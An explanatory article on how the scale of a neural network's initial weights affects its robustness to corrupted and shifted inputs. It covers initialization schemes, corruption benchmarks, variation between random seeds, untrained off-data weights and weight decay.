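# How weight initialization scale affects out-of-distribution robustness of neural networks

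## What are initial weights, and what counts as out-of-distribution robustness?

Weight initialization sets the values of a neural network's weights before training begins. Engineers nearly always draw these values at random, choosing only their typical size and distribution. Out-of-distribution robustness is the trained network's ability to keep giving correct answers on inputs that differ systematically from its training data, such as photographs taken in fog when every training photograph was clear.

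Initial weights can affect out-of-distribution robustness even though training changes these random numbers. Many different settings of the weights fit the same training data, and the starting point influences which of them the network ends up with. Networks with different settings can make the same predictions on clear training images but different predictions on foggy ones.

### A small network and how it trains

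A network that classifies handwritten digits might take in a 28 × 28 pixel image as a list x of 784 numbers and pass it to a hidden layer of, for example, 1,000 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, often adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. This is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. An output layer then computes ten weighted sums of the hidden units' outputs, one score per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer. Without biases, the network computes f(x) = V·ReLU(Ux), where U contains the 784,000 weights of the first layer and V the 10,000 weights of the second. Deeper networks repeat the hidden-layer step before the output layer.

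Training adjusts U and V to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the scores are on labelled examples. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole training set is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch at each step. The update rule is w ← w − ηg, where g is the gradient on the batch and η is the learning rate. Glorot and Bengio (2010) used batches of ten in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*.

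Most training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step: w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg, where λ is a small constant. For plain SGD, this is the same as adding an L2 penalty to the loss, equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Decay also shrinks a weight whose loss gradient g stays at zero, but slowly. With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, the weight takes about 200,000 steps to fall to 37% of its initial value.

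### How large the first weights should be

The simplest random initialization draws each weight from the uniform distribution U(−b, b), in which every value between −b and b is equally likely. This distribution has variance b²/3 and standard deviation b/√3, so U(−0.1, 0.1) has a standard deviation of about 0.058. Gaussian initialization draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Orthogonal initialization draws a whole weight matrix at once, with perpendicular columns of equal length. The initialization scale is the typical size of the initial weights, given as their standard deviation or as a multiple of a standard scheme's scale.

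The standard schemes come from following a signal through the layers. Take a unit with n inputs and independent weights of mean zero and variance σ². Variances of independent terms add up, so its weighted sum s has

Var(s) = nσ² · E[x²],

where E[x²] is the mean square of the inputs. Now suppose those inputs come from ReLU units one layer down, whose own sums s′ are symmetric around zero. ReLU wipes out the negative half, which leaves E[x²] = ½ Var(s′), and therefore

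Var(s) = ½ nσ² · Var(s′).

The signal keeps its size from layer to layer if ½nσ² = 1, which gives σ² = 2/n. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) proposed this variance, and the method is now called He initialization. For n = 784 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.05. The uniform version draws weights between −√(6/n) and √(6/n).

Glorot and Bengio had earlier done the same calculation for activations that are roughly linear near zero, such as tanh, where the factor of ½ is absent. Keeping the signal steady in the forward pass requires a weight variance of 1/inputs, while keeping the gradient steady in the backward pass requires 1/outputs, so they compromised on 2/(inputs + outputs). The heuristic they wanted to replace, U(−1/√n, 1/√n), has variance 1/(3n), a sixth of He's.

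A factor of six compounds across layers. Halving the input of a ReLU halves its output, so in a ReLU network with ten layers of weights, no biases and no normalization layers (which rescale the signals inside a network and would undo the effect), halving every initial weight shrinks the output by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. The predicted class stays the same because all the scores shrink together, but training changes a lot. Each layer's gradient contains the product of the other nine layers' weights, so for a given error at the output it is 2^9 = 512 times smaller, while the weights it updates are only half as large.

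In *How to Start Training*, Hanin and Rolnick (2018) proved that the mean squared length of the signal in a ReLU network stays constant with depth when the weight variance is 2/n, decays exponentially when the variance is smaller, and grows exponentially when it is larger. They then counted how many passes through MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks needed to reach 20% test accuracy, which shows only that learning has begun. They set each network's width equal to its depth. With variance 2/n, a network of depth 100 reached 20% accuracy sooner than one of depth 10.

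He and colleagues also found that a 30-layer network trained with their scheme but stalled with Glorot's. A 14-layer network trained with either scheme, and its error rates on the photo collection ImageNet were 33.82% with He's and 33.90% with Glorot's. The scale affected whether training started, but once it did, a difference of √2 in every layer barely changed ordinary accuracy, at least in that comparison. Neither derivation covers inputs unlike the training data.

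### Why not start at zero

Even if small initial weights help, they can't all be zero, because the network would then learn nothing. In f(x) = V·ReLU(Ux), the gradient for V is the output error times the hidden activations, which are zero when U is zero. The gradient for U is also zero because it contains V as a factor. If the network has biases, the output biases still learn, but the network ends up making the same guess for every image. Giving all weights the same nonzero value helps little, because the hidden units then compute the same thing, receive the same gradient and stay identical. Random initial weights prevent this by making the units differ from the start.

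Tiny random weights do move away from zero during training, but slowly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated how long learning takes in linear networks, which have no activation function. The time depends on u₀, the initial combined strength of all the layers along one pattern in the data. With one hidden layer, learning time grows with the logarithm of 1/u₀, so making u₀ a thousand times smaller adds a fixed amount of time. In the limit of very many layers, the time includes a term proportional to 1/u₀, and the same reduction makes learning take roughly a thousand times as long.

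Weight decay can prevent a network with very small initial weights from learning at all. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, proved that in a linear network with two or more hidden layers, any amount of weight decay makes the all-zero point a local minimum, and a network that starts close enough to it converges back to it. How close depends on the task, and for some tasks even standard initialization schemes can start a deep network within that region. The claim that smaller initial weights are better can therefore hold only within the range where the network still trains.

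### Overall scale, balance between layers, and shape

Experiments on "initialization scale" change different things. The simplest approach is to multiply every initial weight by one factor α, which multiplies the output of a bias-free ReLU network with L layers by α^L. This overall scale also influences whether training changes the network's internal features a lot (the rich regime) or hardly at all (the lazy regime).

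Experimenters can also change the balance between layers. Multiplying the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network without biases by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but changes how it trains. In a linear network with layer strengths a and b, each strength changes at a rate proportional to the other, so nearly all the change happens in the smaller layer. Saxe and colleagues show that the imbalance persists, because a² − b² stays constant throughout training if the steps are small and there is no weight decay. Enlarging only the first layer is therefore a different experiment from enlarging every layer.

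Initial weights with the same variance can still come from distributions of different shapes. In wide networks, the choice between uniform and Gaussian weights hardly matters. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) note in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* that their wide-network results for Gaussian weights also hold for any draw with zero mean and the same finite variance. Orthogonal weights behave differently because an orthogonal matrix stretches every direction equally, while a product of many Gaussian matrices stretches a few directions greatly and shrinks the rest to almost nothing. In deep linear networks, Saxe and colleagues found that learning time stayed constant as depth increased if the initial weights were orthogonal, but grew if they were drawn independently. Combette and colleagues find that orthogonal weights also remove the leading random fluctuations in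 networks of finite width, though their theory covers activations like tanh and sine but not ReLU.

Some changes to the shape of the weight distribution also change its scale. Hanin and Rolnick noticed that two popular software libraries of the time, Keras and PyTorch, truncated the Gaussian at two standard deviations, which lowers the variance to about 77% of the intended value. Over 100 ReLU layers, the mean squared signal then shrinks by a factor of more than 100 billion.

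### The kinds of shift

Accuracy on ordinary test data is the probability that f(x) = y for a new labelled example (x, y) from the same distribution as the training data. A distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the distribution of the data on which the network is later used. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not. For example, a picture of a truck in fog should still be labelled "truck". Most robustness tests in computer vision are meant to test covariate shift, but they differ considerably in how they change the inputs.

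Common corruptions are standard image degradations such as noise, blur, fog and pixelation. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) define corruption robustness as how often f(c(x)) = y, meaning how often a network f gives the correct label y for an image x after a randomly drawn corruption c is applied. Their CIFAR-10-C applies 15 corruptions at five severities to the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to test how a network handles corruptions it has not seen. Four extra corruptions bring the full collection to 950,000 images, according to *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023).

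MNIST-C does the same for handwritten digits. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, picked 15 corruptions from a pool of 31:

- shot noise and impulse noise;
- glass blur and motion blur;
- shearing, scaling, rotating and shifting the digit;
- brightness, fog, spatter and an inverted stripe;
- dotted lines, zigzags, and a filter that keeps only the edges.

A simple convolutional network had 99.22% accuracy on clean digits but averaged 91.21% on the corrupted ones, an error rate about eleven times as high. The drop varied widely by corruption. Shot noise lowered accuracy by one percentage point, while shifting the digit reduced it to 56.33%.

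A domain shift changes the whole source or style of the data. For example, DomainNet contains images of 345 object classes in six styles, including photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches (*MITA*, 2024), so researchers can train a network on some styles and test it on another.

A spurious feature is an input feature that predicts the label in training but not after the shift. If nearly every training picture of a camel contains sand, a network can score well by detecting sand, then fail on a picture of a camel in a car park. Tests with unseen combinations use only features that appeared in training, but combine them in new ways. For example, a network trained on red squares and blue circles is tested on a blue square.

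An adversarial perturbation is a small change to one input that an attacker chooses to maximize the model's error. Adversarial robustness is the probability that f(x + δ) = y for *every* δ up to a small size ε. It is a worst-case measure, unlike corruption robustness, which is an average.

### Why a result on one need not hold for another

Worst-case perturbations can affect a classifier much more than average ones. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, a perturbation in the worst direction changes the score about √d times as much as one of the same length in a random direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the factor is about 55. Networks can therefore resist random noise and still be highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks, a finding that *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites from earlier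 work.

Robustness to adversarial attack does not guarantee robustness to corruptions either. Mu and Gilmer tested three networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, and on MNIST-C these made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as an ordinary network. On brightened digits, one of them had an accuracy of 10.36%, no better than guessing, while the ordinary network had 97.32%. They note that adversarial training does help a great deal on CIFAR-10-C. They attribute the difference to MNIST pixels being nearly all black or white, which lets a network remove small perturbations by rounding each pixel to black or white at about the halfway mark. Presumably this stops working when a corruption brightens the whole image.

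Results on the same corruptions can differ between datasets. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of their benchmark paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported that results on 32 × 32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. This is a problem for research on initial weights, where small images are an obvious choice for experiments because they need little compute.

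Fog and spurious features also differ in what the network can learn about them from the training data. Fog brightens corner pixels that are black in nearly every MNIST training image, so the training data contain almost no information about how to treat them. A spurious feature varies throughout training, and the network goes wrong by learning from it. An initialization scale that helps with one problem could easily do nothing for the other.

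The right scale depends on the goal. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, studied a training method that aims to prove that no perturbation below a given size changes the network's answer. The method tracks an interval of possible values for every unit, and under standard initialization schemes these intervals grow rapidly from layer to layer. Keeping them stable requires weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. For the largest layer in their experiments, with 32,768 inputs, this is about a hundredth of the standard deviation used in He initialization.

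## Does a larger initial scale lower accuracy on corrupted images?

The most direct evidence comes from one small experiment in the appendix of *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021). The paper mainly studies Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many plausible settings of the weights. Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks cope with corrupted images partly because their initial weights are small. They trained a network on MNIST from four initialization scales, and smaller initial weights gave higher accuracy on most corruptions.

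The network had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units. Izmailov and colleagues drew its initial weights from U(−b, b), with b = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0, and trained it by SGD without weight decay or any other regularization. Their explanation is that some border pixels are black in every training image, so the weights on those pixels keep their random initial values and add noise to the network's scores when a corruption brightens the border.

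This kind of network's accuracy on corrupted images has ample room to rise or fall. With regularized SGD, the same architecture scored 98.5% on clean digits, but 70.6% on digits with Gaussian noise, 50.6% on brightened digits and 34.1% on digits with an inverted stripe.

Still, Izmailov and colleagues report the experiment in little detail. They show the accuracies for the four scales only in a chart, with a one-sentence summary, and don't give the learning rate, the number of random seeds or the training loss each network reached.

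### How the four scales compare with standard ones

In the first layer, which has 784 inputs, b = 0.1 is close to the He scale and b = 1.0 is about eleven times that scale. The later layers have only 256 inputs each, so He initialization gives them larger weights, with a standard deviation of 0.088, and the same b is smaller relative to He. Multiplying the ratios for the three weight layers gives the size of the untrained network's output relative to He, if the biases start at zero.

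| Initial weights | First layer, relative to He | Later layers, relative to He | Initial output, relative to He |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0065 | 0.0000005 |
| b = 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.065 | 0.0005 |
| PyTorch default | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| b = 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| b = 1.0 | 11 | 6.5 | 490 |

PyTorch's default initial weights are smaller than those of plain He initialization. *FAR* (2020), a paper on how stable the explanations of a network's predictions are, describes the default as the uniform He scheme with a parameter a = √5. That parameter divides the variance by 1 + a² = 6, which gives the heuristic that Glorot and Bengio wanted to replace. For 784 inputs, the bound b of the uniform distribution is 0.036.

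Nobody would normally train a network from b = 1.0. If the pixel values have a mean square of about 1 after normalization, the ten scores start with a standard deviation of about 690, compared with about 1.4 under He initialization. The usual cross-entropy loss then starts at around a thousand, compared with about 2.3 (ln 10) for tiny weights, which give all ten digits nearly equal probability.

Training can easily go wrong with such large initial weights. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025), when all the initial weights of fully connected networks were multiplied by 5 or 10, training became highly unstable and diverged at many small learning rates. Those networks were trained on a small subset of CIFAR-10, so the result may not carry over to MNIST. But if the b = 1.0 network trained badly, it would also do badly on corrupted digits, whether or not its leftover weights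 were harmful. Its training loss would help show whether it trained badly.

Most of the finding may just be that very large weights hurt accuracy. The claim that weights *below* the standard scale help depends on the comparison between b = 0.1 and the two smaller values, and Izmailov and colleagues don't say how much of the improvement came from that part of the range. Even if 0.01 clearly beat 0.1, PyTorch users would still be unsure what to do, because their default lies between the two.

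### Regularization and other optimizers

Izmailov and colleagues provide indirect evidence in a related experiment in the same appendix. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one with regularization strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, keeping the other settings fixed. Regularization improved accuracy on some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, but SGD without regularization was still competitive. They attribute this to standard initial weights already being small.

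Regularization shrinks leftover weights below their initial values. If leftover weights of ordinary size did great harm, shrinking them should have helped against many corruptions, but it seems to have helped against only some. This suggests that initializing below the standard scale has a modest benefit, perhaps mostly against noise. The inference is indirect, however, because regularization also changes the weights that the network uses on clean digits and may have shrunk the leftover ones only slightly.

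They also compared SGD with three other optimizers on both networks. Adam and Adadelta, which adapt the step size for each weight, did about as well as SGD on the convolutional network. On some corruptions, SGD did better with the fully connected network, while Adam and Adadelta did better with the convolutional one. None of SGD, Adam and Adadelta was consistently best.

L-BFGS, which chooses its steps using an estimate of the loss surface's curvature, did comparatively poorly. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a lack of regularization hurt it, but adding a simple penalty didn't help, and SGD did well without one. Something else about L-BFGS probably matters, so two training runs can differ in robustness for reasons unrelated to the initial scale.

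### Later experiments

No later study appears to have varied the initialization scale and reported accuracy on CIFAR-10-C or on ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to ImageNet photos. A few studies have run similar experiments.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, trained image classifiers in both the lazy and the rich regime, and their datasets included CIFAR-10-C. They moved between the regimes by changing a factor that scales the network's output. Enlarging the initial weights can also make training lazier, but unlike changing the output factor, it leaves larger random values wherever training doesn't change the weights. The two methods could therefore give different results on corrupted images.

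Other training settings can affect performance under shift. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) varied the architecture, optimizer, learning rate and weight decay. They found markedly different out-of-distribution performance among networks with nearly identical training and test accuracy. However, they didn't vary initialization scale, and their main test measured how well a network's features could be used to classify kinds of objects it had never seen, which is a different problem from recognizing familiar objects in corrupted images.

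*PEIRA* (2026) multiplies the initial weights of a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer convolutional network) by 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10, but tests only on clean CIFAR-10 images. One of its two training methods is self-distillation, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by predicting its own internal description of another view of the same image. With self-distillation, accuracy was 49.6%, 77.7%, 81.1% and 46.0% in order of increasing scale, so shrinking the initial weights did not improve accuracy. At the smallest scale, the results of three seeds had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The method that the paper introduces was much less sensitive to scale.

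*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) varies the scale of uniform, Gaussian and orthogonal initial weights and finds that the scale affects robustness to adversarial attacks. However, the networks it tests classify the nodes of a graph, not images.

### How much accuracy varies at a fixed scale

Accuracy on corrupted images can vary a lot between runs that use the same initialization scale but different random seeds. The seed determines the particular initial weights and usually the order of the training images. Any effect of scale has to be distinguished from this variation.

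D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on clean images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On the most severely pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard deviation was smaller for other corruptions, at 0.8 points for reduced contrast, 0.7 for motion blur and 0.3 for brightness. Clean accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do well on corrupted images.

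The test set is too large for sampling noise to explain the result for pixelation. If the copies were equally good and made their errors independently on each of the 50,000 images, their accuracies would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points.

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger network 30 times from the same pretrained weights, with ten runs each of zero, uniform and Gaussian initialization, presumably for the new output layer. (An output layer can start at zero here because the pretrained layers below it already give it useful inputs.) Across all 30 runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on clean images and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. They pooled the three groups, so the results don't show whether the choice of initialization affected accuracy.

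Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found a way to separate real differences between runs from luck with a finite test set. Let pᵢ be the fraction of runs that misclassify image i. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of accuracy across runs on n images is

(1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Jordan subtracted this from the observed variance and multiplied the remainder by n/(n − 1) to estimate how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of new images.

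Across 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, accuracy on the ordinary validation images had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, but the estimated real component was only 0.034. The real component was several times larger on shifted data. It was 0.18 points for both ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, and ImageNet-R, which includes many artistic renderings, and 0.26 for a set of sketches. These differences are still small, and far below those D'Amour and colleagues saw for pixelation. Runs that did well on sketches had no detectable advantage on ObjectNet.

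Some studies find little extra variation under shift. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real applications, reports an average standard deviation of 2.6% out of distribution and 2.0% in distribution, excluding two datasets that measure performance on small subgroups. The variation may be lower because the benchmark provides training data from several sources and a separate shifted set for choosing between models. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds, but for provable resistance to small perturbations, not for accuracy on corrupted images.

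Variation between seeds isn't evidence that the *scale* of the initial weights matters, because training amplifies tiny differences of any kind, and two draws at the same scale can lead to quite different networks. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the order of the training data affected out-of-distribution accuracy about as much as changing the initial weights did, and neither affected in-distribution accuracy. Jordan similarly found that, on clean CIFAR-10 images after long training, changing only the initial weights, only the data order or only the random image augmentations produced as much variation as changing all three. Slightly altering a single initial weight produced a network that disagreed with the original almost as often as one trained from a different seed.

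### What a convincing test would control

Testing this first requires enough seeds. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, as it did for ResNet-50 on pixelated images. With one run at each scale, the gap between two scales would have to be almost 7 points to exceed two standard errors. Detecting a 1-point difference by the same standard takes about 46 runs at each scale. Small MNIST networks may well vary less, but someone would have to measure that. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, in medical imaging too, variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

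*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) shows that accuracy under shift often rises steadily with accuracy on clean test data, though with substantial scatter for some ImageNet-C corruptions. An initial scale that improves clean accuracy will therefore tend to improve accuracy on corrupted images too. A researcher interested in robustness should compare networks with similar clean accuracy, or at least report both accuracies.

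The training recipe also matters when judging whether an effect of initial scale is big enough to care about. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists two versions of ResNet-50, one trained with a modern recipe that includes stronger data augmentation. The modern recipe lowers the error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 66.5, on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100, and raises clean accuracy from 75.7% to 80.7%. An effect of initial scale would be more useful if it added to a gain like this than if it appeared only in networks trained without augmentation or weight decay.

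The networks should also reach the same training loss. A learning rate that works at b = 0.01 may make training diverge at b = 1.0, so the experimenter would have to tune the rate separately for each scale and then stop every run at the same loss.

Finally, using a single b for layers of different widths confounds overall scale with the balance between layers. A cleaner sweep would multiply each layer's He standard deviation by a common factor, testing several values between 0.1 and 2, the range used in practice. A second sweep could enlarge only the first layer's initial weights and shrink the output layer's to keep the untrained network's scores the same size. If accuracy on corrupted images still fell, very large initial scores could not be the reason.

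## Why do weights that training never changes matter on new inputs?

Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight only if the input it multiplies is nonzero in at least one training example. In the digit network f(x) = V·ReLU(Ux), hidden unit j computes the sum sⱼ = Σᵢ Uⱼᵢxᵢ before applying the ReLU. The gradient of the loss L for one of its weights is

∂L/∂Uⱼᵢ = δⱼxᵢ, where δⱼ = ∂L/∂sⱼ.

If pixel i is black in every training image, xᵢ is always zero, and so is the gradient for Uⱼᵢ, the weight from that pixel to hidden unit j. Without weight decay, Uⱼᵢ still has its random initial value when training ends. Clean test images are nearly always black at pixel i too, so the weight rarely affects them and ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. But if noise brightens the pixel, the hidden unit adds the new brightness times this random weight to its sum. Izmailov and colleagues attribute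 the results of their MNIST sweep to these random additions.

### How large is the effect?

Suppose a corruption adds independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 to 100 pixels that were black throughout training. If the initial weights came from U(−b, b), each has variance b²/3. The noise changes a hidden unit's sum by a random amount with variance

100 × (b²/3) × 0.5² ≈ 8.3b²,

which is a standard deviation of about 2.9b. For b = 1, the sum typically shifts by about 2.9. For b = 0.01, it shifts by about 0.03.

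How much 2.9 matters depends on how large the sum already was. Before training, the other 684 pixels also contribute in proportion to b. If their mean square is 1, their contribution has a standard deviation of about 15b, so the noise is 19% of it at any b. Smaller initial weights help only because training changes the other weights. If the task needs sums of around 3, training from b = 0.01 has to increase the useful weights about twentyfold, while the leftover weights don't change. The noise is then about 1% of the sum. A network that starts from b = 1 already has large sums, and its useful weights may stay large, so the noise could remain near 19%.

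The comparison between leftover and learned weights also appears in a bound by He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*. They consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, and train both layers. For hidden unit i, let wᵢ be the learned first-layer weights, aᵢ the leftover ones, vᵢ the output weight and hᵢ the unit's contribution to the output on the data. If a new input differs from the data by y in the directions that training left out, the squared change in the output, integrated over the data region, is at most

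Σᵢ ( |aᵢ·y|² ‖∇hᵢ‖² / ‖wᵢ‖² + C vᵢ² |aᵢ·y|³ / (3‖wᵢ‖) ),

for a constant C that depends on the number of data dimensions. For a given trained function on the data, vᵢ‖wᵢ‖ is fixed, and both terms then depend on the leftover weights only through their size relative to the learned ones. Halving that ratio cuts the first term to a quarter and the second to an eighth.

### From black pixels to off-data directions

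An always-black pixel is the simplest case of an off-data direction, a direction in input space along which the training inputs do not vary. Another case is the difference between two neighbouring pixels that are equally bright in every training image. Their weights always receive the same gradient, so training changes the sum of the weights but leaves their difference at its random initial value. When noise makes the pixels unequal, that difference affects the network's output.

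Let v be a unit vector with v·x = 0 for every training input x. The gradient for a hidden unit's weight vector u is a weighted sum of training inputs, all of them perpendicular to v, so v·u keeps its initial value throughout training. Moving a new input by a distance t along v changes the unit's weighted sum of its inputs by t(v·u).

He, Tsai and Ward demonstrate this on MNIST. They took a network with 98.14% test accuracy and found the direction along which the training images vary least. The variance in that direction was about 5 × 10¹⁶ times smaller than in the most variable one. Changing the first-layer weights along this direction made no visible difference to the output on a digit 2 until they also moved the image in the same direction.

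An input can also be constant but nonzero. Many recipes subtract the average brightness from every pixel, which gives black pixels a constant negative value c. The gradient for a weight on such a pixel is then cδⱼ, and the gradient for the unit's bias is δⱼ, so the weight changes by c times as much as the bias. Izmailov and colleagues cover this case by treating the bias as one more weight, which shows that the weight minus c times the bias stays at its initial value. The weights from one unit to all its always-black pixels therefore change by the same amount during training, and the differences between them keep their random initial values. Zero-mean noise still affects the unit through the random part of these weights. A uniform brightening also affects it through the shared change, which smaller initial weights need not reduce. Izmailov and colleagues normalized their images, so this probably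 applies to their sweep.

Off-data directions always exist when there are fewer training examples than input dimensions. A hundred images of 784 pixels span at most 100 dimensions, so at least 684 dimensions contain no training data. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the corresponding weights a "frozen subspace".

The optimizer also affects what training leaves unchanged. Adam does not change the weight on a pixel that is always zero, because the gradient is still zero. But it scales each weight's step separately, so it can move the weights along a direction combining several pixels along which plain SGD would never move them.

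### What theory says about the initial scale

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out how sensitive a trained network is along off-data directions. Their network has d inputs, m hidden units, no biases and one output,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x),

whose sign gives the predicted class, +1 or −1. The training data lie in a flat subspace through the origin, with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ off-data directions. Melamed and colleagues draw the first-layer weights from a Gaussian with variance 1/d, half of He's, and train them with gradient descent or SGD on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yN(x))). They set each output weight uᵢ to +1/√m or −1/√m at random and do not train it.

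Theorem 4.1 is about how fast the output changes as the input moves. Take any point x₀ in the data subspace, and suppose k of the m hidden units are active there. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the off-data part of the gradient of N with respect to the input has length at least

√(kℓ / (2md)).

If half the units are active and half the directions are off-data, this is about 0.35.

The proof rotates the input space until the last ℓ coordinates of every training example are zero. It can do this without loss of generality because Gaussian initial weights have the same distribution in every direction and gradient descent works the same way in the rotated space. Training then never changes the last ℓ weights of each unit. The off-data gradient is the sum of these unchanged weight vectors over the k units active at x₀, each multiplied by ±1/√m. The unchanged weights don't affect training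 or which units are active at x₀, so the k vectors in the sum are independent and Gaussian. Each of the sum's ℓ coordinates has variance k/(md), so its expected squared length is kℓ/(md), and its actual squared length is rarely less than half that.

A steep slope at x₀ does not guarantee that a short step flips the prediction, because units can switch on and off along the way. Theorem 5.1 proves that such a step exists. Its direction is the sum of the leftover vectors of all units with negative output weights, minus the sum for units with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each unit responds mainly to its own leftover vector in this sum. The squared length of that vector is about ℓ/d, while its overlap with all the others together is only about √(ℓm)/d. A step in this direction therefore raises the sums of the negative units and lowers those of the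 positive ones, which turns a positive prediction negative. The opposite step works for negative predictions. The same line thus works for every input in the data subspace, with a step no longer than

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current prediction.

The theorem holds with high probability, but only in very high dimensions, because it requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). With 784 inputs, this allows at most three hidden units. The guaranteed step is also long at that size. It is about 45 times the network's output if a quarter of the units are active with the right sign and nearly every direction is off-data, whereas an image with a mean square pixel value of 1 has length 28. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on ℓ as a limitation of their proof technique, so real networks may be more vulnerable than the theorem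 can show.

The initial scale enters in Theorem 6.1. If the first-layer weights start with standard deviation β, the off-data gradient at x₀ has length at most

β√(2kℓ / m),

again with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). The proof bounds the same Gaussian sum from above. The lower bound from Theorem 4.1 becomes β√(kℓ/(2m)), so the gradient grows in proportion to β. The output on the data doesn't shrink in the same way, because the logistic loss still rewards outputs well away from zero.

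Melamed and colleagues suggest β = 1/(d√2), which limits the off-data gradient to 1/√d. For 784 inputs, this makes the initial weights about 40 times smaller than the standard ones in their setting. They roughly estimate that an off-data perturbation must then be about as large as the input to change the prediction. Longer training does not weaken the dependence on β, whereas in the bounds of *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, the influence of the initial weights can fade over many epochs.

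### Weight decay as a substitute

Weight decay can make up for a large start, because it shrinks even weights that have no loss gradient. After T steps, a leftover weight has shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^T, and in Theorem 6.2 the bound on the off-data gradient shrinks by the same factor:

(1 − ηλ)^T · √(2kℓ / (md)).

For these weights, training with decay is equivalent to starting smaller and training without it.

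With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a tenfold reduction takes about 46,000 steps, or 98 passes through the 60,000 MNIST training images in batches of 128. The 40-fold reduction that Melamed and colleagues suggest would take about 74,000 steps. Most recipes also lower the learning rate during training, which slows the decay. If the rate averages half its initial value, the same reduction takes twice as many steps. Ordinary weight decay can therefore erase most of the large initial weights in these directions, but only in a long run.

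He, Tsai and Ward reach the same conclusion for ReLU networks of any depth with every layer trained. The leftover first-layer weights stay fixed under plain gradient descent and decay to zero under a suitable L2 penalty. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes another training method that shrinks these weights. A linear network trained this way eventually performed as well as one from which the researchers had removed these weights by hand, and its error no longer depended on the initial scale.

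### Experiments with small first-layer weights

Melamed and colleagues first trained networks on toy data they could plot. One dataset had seven points on a line in the plane, and the network had 100 hidden units with biases. They trained both layers, unlike in the theory. With PyTorch's default initialization, the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, ran close to the data line, so a short step off the line could change the prediction. Dividing the initial weights by 3 moved the boundary much further away, and so did keeping the default initialization and adding L2 regularization.

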